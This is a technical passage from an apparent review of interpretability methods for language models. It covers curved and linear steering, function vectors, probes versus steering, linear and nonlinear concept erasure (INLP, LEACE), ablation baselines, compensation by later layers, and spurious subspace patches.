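In both spline experiments, the curved path passes through the average activations that real inputs produce for the intermediate values. Two possible explanations both predict that this path will work better than a straight one. The model may compute with the curve, so that later layers use an activation's position along it. Or the curved path may only keep activations near those that ordinary inputs produce, while the straight path moves them into regions where later layers behave unpredictably.

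The explanations differ about the parts of the curve between the averages. If the model computes with the curve, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent something in between, and ordinary inputs should sometimes produce it. Moving an activation to that point should also have an effect that moving it the same distance off the curve does not have. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran this control for the days of the week in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B.

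They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", fitted a closed spline through the average layer 2 activation for each of the seven days, and moved the activation around it at a constant speed. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They also measured how strongly a small change in any direction at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days and in bands extending outwards from them, like spokes. Earlier studies found that ordinary activations tend to lie in such regions of low sensitivity, which suggests the arcs between the days are off-distribution.

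An activation between those for two neighbouring days would most naturally represent a time of day. Like Engels and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues found that early times shift the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size.

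They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded the hour it predicted. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day along the circle had almost no effect on the hour. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early phrases, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore uses the time of day, but not through the position between two days. Uncertainty between two days also did not produce activations that filled the arcs between days, and neither did weekday names in tens of thousands of web page excerpts.

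For weekdays, the second explanation fits better. Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth changes don't contradict this, because they steered at layer 28, where Gupta and colleagues also got smoother changes than at layer 2. Gupta and colleagues expect late layers to represent the model's prediction rather than the day mentioned in the text. A prediction can shift gradually from one day to another even if the model never represents anything between them.

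Part of the step pattern comes from the weekday names being separate output tokens. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these tokens, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not extend to a mean, an age or a character count. For the mean, one could fit the spline without the activations for 500, check whether the point at 500 still produces the right mean and spread, and compare it with an equally long step off the curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something close to the first part of this test when they left numbers out of their helix fit.

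### Curves inside flat subspaces

Even if a model computes with a curve, the feature may still be linear in the wider sense of having its own flat subspace, as the circles of days and months do. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted all their language-model curves inside 64 principal components. The spheres in Raval and colleagues' simulation also lie in flat subspaces.

Every point on a spline through nine averages is a weighted sum of those averages, with weights that add up to 1, so the spline lies in the flat subspace of at most eight dimensions that contains them. A researcher who patched this whole subspace from a prompt with a mean of 500 would not need to know the shape of the curve. The success of curved steering is therefore evidence against the model encoding the mean along a single direction, but not against it encoding the mean in a flat subspace of several dimensions.

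Another result from Sarfati and colleagues is harder to reconcile with linearity in the wider sense. If the mean and the spread had separate flat subspaces, one could predict the average activation for any combination of the two by starting from the average for μ = 500 and σ = 100 and adding the changes for the new mean and the new spread. They made these predictions from two splines, one for each quantity, but the predictions did not match the real averages. The two quantities evidently interact, so replacing a subspace to change the mean could also change the spread. They inferred this interaction by comparing average activations and did not test it by patching.

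## Steering vectors that work where nothing can be decoded, and the reverse

Small steps along a straight line can change a feature even if no direction encodes it, so we can't conclude from successful steering alone that the model encodes something along the vector. Researchers have found vectors that steer a model where they could not decode the answer, and they have also decoded features that they could not steer.

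### Why a small push nearly always works

Let f(h) be a number that the later layers compute from an activation h, such as the score of the word "queen". If f is smooth, then for a small strength a,

f(h + a·v) ≈ f(h) + a·∇f(h)·v

The gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast f changes with each neuron. Unless the gradient is zero, adding a little of it to h raises f, and so does adding a little of any vector less than 90° from it. This is true however the network encodes its features.

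In an earlier example, the length of a two-neuron activation encoded a word's position, which made position a nonlinear feature. At (3, 4), the gradient of the length is (0.6, 0.8), and adding 0.1 times this vector raises the length from 5 to 5.1. Adding the same amount at (−3, −4) lowers the length to 4.9. A vector that works on many inputs is therefore better evidence of a linear code than one that works on a single input. It is not proof, because if every activation had positive coordinates, adding (1, 1) would lengthen all of them even though length is a nonlinear function of the activation.

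The formula also implies that v and v + u steer equally well if u is perpendicular to the gradient of every output score. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that language models have many such vectors u. They steered two models towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. On average, this changed the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. We would expect a change this small even if the model used exactly one direction for the trait, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The result therefore shows that steering can't identify the direction, but a single direction may still exist.

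*Steerable but Not Decodable* cites a more striking case, in which researchers found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code. For small steps, this too is compatible with a single preferred direction, the gradient. If 800 perpendicular vectors of equal length have the same effect, each has at most 1/√800, or about 3.5%, of the effect of an equally long vector along the gradient.

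### Function vectors

If a prompt gives a model the pairs hot/cold and big/small, followed by "fast", the model will probably answer "slow". A function vector is meant to replace the examples, so adding it to the activation should make the model give antonyms without seeing any examples. The original method computes this vector by adding up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for using the examples (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025, *Steering off Course*).

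In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf used a simpler method. Nadaf averaged the last token's activation over 15 prompts with five examples each and subtracted the average for the same 15 questions without examples. The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capital cities and first letters, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nadaf classed each of the 72 combinations in two ways:

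- **Steerable:** with the best layer and strength, the function vector produces the right answer more than 10% of the time.
- **Decodable:** at the best layer, the logit lens ranks the answer's first token among its top ten more than 10% of the time, in runs without the function vector.

| | Decodable | Not decodable |
|---|---|---|
| **Steerable** | 58 | 10 |
| **Not steerable** | 3 | 1 |

Nadaf unexpectedly found more answers that were steerable but not decodable than the reverse. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a function vector for capital cities gave 88% accuracy with the best prompt wording, while decoding with the logit lens reached 5.6%.

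However, the two tests concern different variables. A function vector is the same for every input, so it can make the model name a capital but can't contain "Paris". The logit lens tests whether "Paris" can be decoded, and does so in runs where the model often isn't doing the task. Without examples or steering, this Llama model named the capital only 8% of the time. An answer the model hasn't computed can't be decoded, whether or not the model encodes answers linearly. Nadaf likewise concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers. Passing the vectors through the output layer gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for tasks with over 90% steering accuracy.

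Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered runs. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens's accuracy on object colours from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama model, its accuracy on capitals stayed below 8%. The Llama result is puzzling because the logit lens at the last layer is the model's own output. Scoring may explain part of it, since an answer anywhere in the first few tokens is correct under the steering score, while the logit lens result is based only on the first token. On the first-letter task, even an output that repeated the whole word would be correct under the steering score.

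### What better decoders recovered

Nadaf then tried two more flexible decoders. One was a tuned lens, which in this version rescales and shifts each neuron before applying the output layer. It recovered only one of the 14 cases that Nadaf classed as steerable but not decodable in this part of the study.

The other decoder was a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer. Nadaf tested it on words held out from training and compared it with an identical probe trained on shuffled answers. The nonlinear probe recovered five of the ten cases in the table above. The clearest was the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where the probe scored 91%, the shuffled version 35% and the logit lens 8%. The activation evidently contains the letter in a form that the output layer can't decode. Nadaf did not train a linear probe on the tasks, so that form may still be linear.

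Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder, but the probe could hardly have succeeded in most of them:

- **Object colours (three cases):** There are only about eight colours, and the score counts the top ten guesses. A probe that lists every colour for every object gets nearly full marks, and the shuffled probes scored 88% to 99%.
- **Synonyms (one case):** Most words have their own synonym, so the probe had probably never seen the answers to the test words. Plurals and capitals have the same problem. On both, the probe scored 0% in the Gemma models, where the logit lens scored 80% to 93%.
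- **First letters in the base Llama model (one case):** The real probe scored 33% and the shuffled one 31%. This is the only one of the five that looks like a fair failure, and a stronger probe might still succeed.

Sometimes a feature seems undecodable because the researcher has misidentified what the intervention changes. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) used DAS to find a subspace where interventions could correct three models' mistakes in checking arithmetic. The subspace appeared to encode whether the arithmetic was true, but on new examples a probe for the truth did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's own prediction was perfect. The intervention can succeed without any representation of the truth because reversing a wrong verdict corrects it.

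When the steering vector targets an answer rather than a task, decoding accuracy predicts steering success much better. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five models on 24 sets of questions, each with two possible answers. The logit lens's best accuracy on a set correlated strongly (0.86 to 0.91) with how much steering could raise the probability of the target answer. For continents, the logit lens reached 70%, and steering raised the probability by 77 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B. For odd and even numbers, the logit lens stayed below 5%, and steering typically added less than one point. Billa suggests that the later layers pass a steering vector on almost linearly, so it works if the output layer would map it to the target word, which is roughly what the logit lens measures.

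### Errors that a probe can detect but steering can't fix

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied the mistakes of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A linear probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy. The signal is statistically reliable but weak. Always guessing "other" would score 66.7%, and the probe caught only 34% of the overthinking errors.

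Liu then tried 29 versions of linear steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved the model's accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the interventions.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steering with a vector for the detected type of error | −0.2 |
| Steering along the direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Projecting out the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
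| Projecting out random directions | +0.3 |
| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 |

The vectors changed 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but most of the changes were not improvements. Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction largely overlaps with the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, so pushing along it disturbs computation that the model needs. A refusal direction, which Liu used as a control, had almost no such overlap and did steer the model.

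These results are not strong evidence that the error is encoded nonlinearly. The probe read the last token of a finished answer. At the end of the question, before the model answered, a probe scored only 54.4% (chance was 50%), so the signal may be a result of the mistake rather than its cause. Correcting the mistakes also requires different changes on different questions, since the right option may be A on one and C on the next. In the small-step formula, f would be the score of the right option, and the direction of its gradient would vary from question to question. The nonlinear edit can adapt to the activation, as curved steering does, which might explain why it corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104.

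### Steering vectors and autoencoder features

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla found that a concept's steering vector rarely matched its feature in a sparse autoencoder, though one might expect a match if each concept had a single direction. Shukla tested 950 concepts, using four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, by breaking each vector down into autoencoder features and checking whether the concept's own feature was among the top 20. This happened at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Where vectors did seem to match features, the features mostly concerned formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on the output, yet they were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

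A steering vector matches an autoencoder feature for the same concept only if the concept has a direction, the autoencoder has found it, the feature is labelled correctly, and the vector points along that direction. The small-step argument gives a reason to doubt the last condition even if features are linear. Gradient descent can produce any vector that changes the output, whether or not ordinary activations vary along it. A vector computed as the difference between two averages also reflects anything else that distinguishes the two sets of examples, including their formatting.

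Shukla's result is therefore evidence against treating a steering vector as the model's representation of a concept. It does not show whether the concept is linear or whether the autoencoder is any good. Steering along the autoencoder's own feature would be more informative, because success would show that the feature can at least control the concept. How well autoencoders steer is disputed. Da Silva and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders steered worse than simple baselines such as prompting, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform them.

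### Why the same vector works on one input and fails on another

Whether a steering vector works can depend on details as small as the wording of a prompt. In Nadaf's study, the antonym vector for the base Llama model scored 92% with the wording "Given the word X, the antonym is" and 10% with "X has the opposite meaning of". Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and a similar method on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models did not improve, and some got worse. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that two function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. According to *SteeringControl* (2025), success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

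A steering vector is usually an average of differences between pairs of activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual differences point in similar directions. This fits the small-step formula, in which adding a fixed vector raises f only on inputs where the gradient of f is less than 90 degrees from that vector.

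Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They assume that every concept has a fixed direction, but they don't assume that independent concepts are all at right angles to each other, which is impossible if there are more concepts than dimensions.

If a prompt has activation r, and r′ is an activation that would produce fluent text expressing the target concept, then the difference d = r′ − r is the axis of a cylinder. Because d is a weighted sum of concept directions, the components of that sum perpendicular to d must cancel out. A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely points along d, so it usually has a component perpendicular to d. Gao and colleagues describe this component by its angle in a plane perpendicular to d. At some angles, which they call sensitive sectors, it promotes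 the target concept, while at others it promotes competing concepts and delays or suppresses the target.

They prove that d does not reveal where these sectors are. Suppose three concepts have the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (1, 0). The difference (1.2, 0) could be either (0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) or 1.2·(1, 0). Two prompts with the same axis can therefore have different mixtures of concepts and respond differently to the same vector.

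Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vectors, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. Prompts with similar axes did not respond more similarly to steering (the correlation was −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but noisy measurements could also produce it. For individual prompts, they also found stable sectors in which steering made a target sentence more or less likely.

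The small-step argument predicts such sectors in any smooth network. A sideways step of length ρ at angle φ changes f by about

ρ·G·cos(φ − φ₀)

where G and φ₀ are the length and angle of the gradient's projection onto the plane. If G is not zero, half of the angles raise f and the other half lower it, whether or not concepts have fixed directions. The cylinder may be a good description of how steering fails, but the sectors are not evidence for the linear concepts that the hypothesis assumes. The proof also covers only predictions from d and the steering vector. A researcher who can compute the gradient for a prompt has more to go on.

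### What the four combinations support

Suppose a researcher tries to steer a feature with a fixed vector and to decode the same feature with a trained linear probe.

| Steering | Decoding | Supported | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The feature is linearly readable, and the vector can control the output | The model uses this direction on ordinary inputs |
| Works | Fails | The vector can control the output | The feature is nonlinear |
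| Fails | Works | The activations contain information about the feature | The model uses the information, or encodes it nonlinearly |
| Fails | Fails | These linear methods do not find the feature | The feature is absent |

The evidence for a linear code is strongest when the same vector works for both decoding and steering across many inputs, as it did for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. If only steering works, the next step is to check whether the vector changes some other variable, such as the task or the model's prediction. If only decoding works, the probe may be detecting a by-product of the computation.

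Nadaf labels cases where decoding and steering both fail "information absent", but the small recurrent networks discussed earlier are a counterexample. Linear probes and linear patches both failed on these networks, even though the networks stored nearly every sequence correctly.

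## Erasing a concept linearly and finding it still there

An ablation tests whether a model needs a feature. If researchers remove the feature and the model performs worse, it presumably needed the feature, and otherwise it presumably didn't. Both inferences assume that the edit removed all of the feature and nothing else.

Concept erasure means removing a labelled property, such as gender or part of speech, from a layer's activations. Most erasure methods remove only the information a linear probe could detect, but the rest of the network may be able to use information that such a probe can't detect.

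### Removing directions until a linear probe fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

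"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-associated and 7,500 most female-associated words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still identified a word's gender association 85.0% of the time.

They had picked these words by their position along a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", so the label was linear to begin with. A nonlinear probe that succeeds after linear erasure does not show that the property was originally encoded nonlinearly, because the probe may be predicting the label from a combination of the words' other traits.

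In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties a model needs. They erased six grammatical and semantic properties from the activations that BERT uses to predict words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the time before erasure. As a control, they instead removed the same number of random directions.

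| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
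| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, yet erasing that information did no harm, so a property can be decodable without being needed at that layer. Erasing parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations did almost as much damage as erasing the relations.

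Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to about 93% or more for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. For grammatical relations, INLP had evidently removed other useful information.

### Making the class averages equal

INLP removes far more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection, computed from the averages of the two classes, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

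Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under every convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation.

A linear predictor gives the activation x the score b + w·x, so its average score for a class is b plus w times the class's average activation. With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that probes usually minimise, replacing each score in a class with the class's average score can't increase the expected loss. If the average activations are equal across classes, this gives every activation the same score, so a constant predictor does at least as well. If they differ, a linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy than any constant predictor by giving a little weight to the difference.

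LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺·P·W·(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a property with two classes, the formula reduces to

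r(x) = x − Δ · [Δᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(x − μ)] / [Δᵀ·Σ⁻¹·Δ]

where Δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE therefore reads the property with the vector Σ⁻¹Δ and subtracts along a different vector, Δ. This is the distinction between probes and steering vectors from the first section, and the covariance supplies the inner product that papers on ablation seldom mention.

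When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the tags slightly better than guessing. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech, because INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE did the most at layer 11.

They then erased part of speech at every layer of larger language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. In Pythia-12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would give 2.66. Losing grammatical information can't by itself make a model worse than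 that, so the edits must also have disrupted Pythia's other computations.

### Four points that linear erasure leaves alone

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations (h₁, h₂) are the four points (±1, ±1), all equally common. The label is the sign of h₁·h₂, a version of exclusive-or.

| Activation | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + |
| (−1, −1) | + |
| (1, −1) | − |
| (−1, 1) | − |

Both classes have the average (0, 0), so Δ is zero, P is zero, and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. Multiplying the two numbers still recovers the label every time. If a network's entire task were to output this label, ablating the label with LEACE would not change the output, and a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't need it.

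The points are arranged like the black and white discs in the simplified picture of Othello-GPT, where one coordinate encoded whose disc it was and the other encoded whose turn it was. LEACE would leave disc colour untouched there too.

The theorem concerns loss, not accuracy. A classifier that outputs "+" only when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1 gets three of the four points right, even though the two classes have equal averages. But a linear probe trained with cross-entropy on these points would learn to give both neurons zero weight.

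Projecting out a direction erases the label only if the direction is one of the two axes. Removing h₁, for example, leaves only h₂, which carries no information about the label, but it also removes whatever else h₁ encodes. Projecting out the diagonal (1, 1) leaves h₁ − h₂, which is 0 for the "+" points and 2 or −2 for the others, so a nonlinear classifier can still recover the label.

### What remains in real activations

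In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an erased attribute LEACE leaves in the activations of four vision models. They tested 85 combinations of a face attribute to erase and a task to preserve. Their score is the probability that a probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Probe | Score after LEACE |
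|---|---|
| Linear, on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear, on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row is not evidence that the erasure worked, because the theorem guarantees that result. On new images, the class averages differ slightly from those LEACE equalised, so even a linear probe does a little better than chance.

Equal averages over a whole dataset also don't imply equal averages within each part of it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after they retrained the classifier on the erased representations. Gender could still affect predictions within a profession, even though no linear classifier could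 find it across all the biographies.

Erasure can also make the opposite error and remove something other than the concept. He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from a model's representations of X-rays. They wanted to preserve detection of a collapsed lung, which appears in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After erasure with LEACE, any linear score for a collapsed lung must have the same average in both groups, although the condition is eight times as common in one of them. A linear probe's performance at detecting the condition fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a nonlinear probe's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

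Suppose a model encodes the collapsed lung along one direction and doesn't encode the tube at all. The average activations with and without a tube still differ, because the two groups contain different proportions of collapsed lungs. Using LEACE to erase the tube would then remove the model's direction for a collapsed lung. The model's diagnoses would get worse, and it would seem to have relied on the tube. Removing random directions would not expose the mistake, since few of them overlap much with the collapsed-lung direction. Equalising the averages separately among images with and without the condition avoids much of the damage, and when He and colleagues did this, the linear probe's score rose to 0.865.

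### Erasing nonlinear information

Kernels, which some steering methods also use, offer one way to erase more than linear erasure does. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) expanded each word vector into a longer list of nonlinear functions of its entries, erased gender linearly from that list, and trained a network to make the corresponding change to the original vector. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel identified gender only 59% of the time on average. A classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they used for the erasure.

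*Shielded Representations* (2023) instead adapts INLP by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network. It moves each activation along the network's gradient towards the surface where the network assigns both classes equal probability, so the direction of the edit depends on the activation, as in curved steering. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) match the whole distributions of the classes rather than just their averages, and find that the concept becomes harder to recover as they keep fewer dimensions.

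Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that kernel methods fall short because they erase a concept only linearly from an expanded list of features computed from the activations. Classifiers that combine those features nonlinearly may still recover the concept. In their tests on BERT, the best earlier methods left the concept 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of networks to transform the activations until a general measure of statistical dependence on the concept is close to zero. It reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance, but also lost information about the main task.

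Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced this loss in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* by training an encoder to produce a representation z that is independent of the concept c, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from z and c together. In the exclusive-or example, z = h₁ would be ideal because it is independent of the label c, and the decoder can use both to recover h₂ = c·h₁.

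The table compares how much erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies reduces performance. The first two rows come from Belrose and colleagues and the others from Simai and colleagues. The two studies use different classifiers, so a gap of a few points between them means little.

| Method | Protects against | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | Nothing | 79.3% |
| LEACE, classifier retrained | Linear probes | 78.1% |
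| Obliviator, without profession labels | Nonlinear probes | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Nonlinear probes | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | Nonlinear probes | about 74% |

Much of the apparent loss of other information from nonlinear erasure was therefore due to the method. The loss also depends on the model, and Akbari and colleagues found that it was smaller for representations from Llama and DeepSeek models than for those from BERT and GPT-2. Some loss is unavoidable, because a profession held mostly by women reveals something about gender. This correlation also means that the guarantee Simai and colleagues prove doesn't strictly apply here, since it assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation.

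Most of these experiments measure what new classifiers can recover, not what the original model uses. An ablation has to put an edited activation back into the model, and z is not an activation that the model can process. One could decode z with a randomly chosen value of c, but the result depends on the encoder. In the exclusive-or example, z = h₂ works as well as z = h₁. If we change the label from "+" to "−", an encoder with z = h₁ turns (1, 1) into (1, −1), while one with z = h₂ turns it into (−1, 1). Only the second edit would affect a later layer that uses h₁ for another purpose.

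Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were produced. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### What to put in place of the ablated value

Even a complete ablation can mislead, because researchers must replace the removed value with something. The neuron in the earlier example, which has the value 7 on every input, carries no information about the input. Setting it to zero may still ruin the output, because later layers were trained with a 7 there. Mean ablation would change nothing, since the mean is also 7. When days of the week lie on a circle, however, the mean is the centre, which no ordinary input produces. Resampling uses a real activation from another input, but usually one for the wrong day.

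Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of misleading or inconsistent replacement values "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component is set to a

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses gradient descent to find the ablation constant, starting from the mean. The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's.

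Li and Janson tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resampling and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information about the input, so at least 88.9% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zeros rather than the missing information. Optimal ablation may still include some spoofing, since every available constant might give the later layers slightly misleading input.

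### Later layers that make up for the loss

A model can also compensate for an ablation, which masks its effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. They applied the logit lens to the layer's own output, which gives its direct contribution to the score of the predicted word, and they resampled that output to see how far the score fell.

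For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the same word. Some later feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the predicted word, also lowered it less.

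Suppose a layer contributes 3 points to an answer's score and a later layer contributes 1. If ablating the first layer makes the second contribute 3, the total falls from 4 to 3, and the first layer seems to be worth only 1 point. McGrath and colleagues found that this compensation was partial on average. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts doesn't explain the compensation.

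Later layers can also compensate for concept erasure by copying the concept back from other tokens or computing it again. For this reason, researchers working on Othello-GPT had to edit its board representation at several layers. Erasing a concept at every layer limits the problem, but LEACE erases only linear information.

### What null and positive results prove

If the output doesn't change after LEACE, it did not depend on the component that LEACE removed, at that layer and on those inputs. The model may still use the concept in a form that leaves the class averages equal, or recover it in a later layer. The null result would be stronger if nonlinear probes also failed on new data, both overall and within groups, and the concept did not reappear in later layers, though a better probe might still find it.

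If performance falls, the output depended on something that the edit changed. To attribute the fall to the concept, researchers need to rule out other causes: the number of dimensions removed, the replacement value and any correlated features. The part-of-speech results for BERT and LLaMA rule out the number of dimensions, since removing random directions did much less harm. They are less convincing on correlated features, because a word's identity usually determines its part of speech, and it is hard to erase one without damaging the other.

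A positive result does not show that the concept is linear either. In the exclusive-or example, removing h₁ makes the label unrecoverable, although no direction encodes it. The same caution applies to refusal, which researchers often describe as one removable direction. A behaviour can depend on a direction that is only part of how the model represents it.

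## Patches that join two unrelated directions

DAS learns which direction to patch, and training checks only whether patching changes the output as an algorithm predicts. The learned direction may carry a feature that the network uses, or it may mix two unrelated directions, one that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but doesn't vary with the input. Patching along the mixture uses differences in the first to move the activation along the second, which changes the output. This can happen even when DAS learns only a rotation, so limiting it to linear maps does not rule out spurious features.

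### One direction that does more than the whole layer

Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b. On ordinary inputs, a is 1 if the input has some property and −1 if it doesn't, and b is always 0. Later layers use b but not a, so changing b would change the output. The table shows several patches from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0).

| Patch | Result | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
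| b alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The source and base differ by √2 along (1, 1)/√2, so patching that direction adds (1, 1) to the base. The result, (0, 1), is off-distribution, and it changes the output even though patching the whole layer does not. Patching a direction at an angle θ to the a axis changes b by sin 2θ, which is largest at 45°. Training that rewards a change in the output will therefore favour an equal mixture of a and b.

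*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls directions like a "causally disconnected" and directions like b "dormant". It gives an example of such a pair in a small network, where an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the third neuron copies the input to the output. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 1 into x = −1 gives the activation (0, 1, −1) and an output of 1. Patching the third neuron gives the same output. Someone who looked only at outputs would conclude that the first two neurons carry the signal, although it passes through the third.

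### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one in the previous section, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, the running total to which every attention head and feed-forward block adds its output. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to play no significant part.

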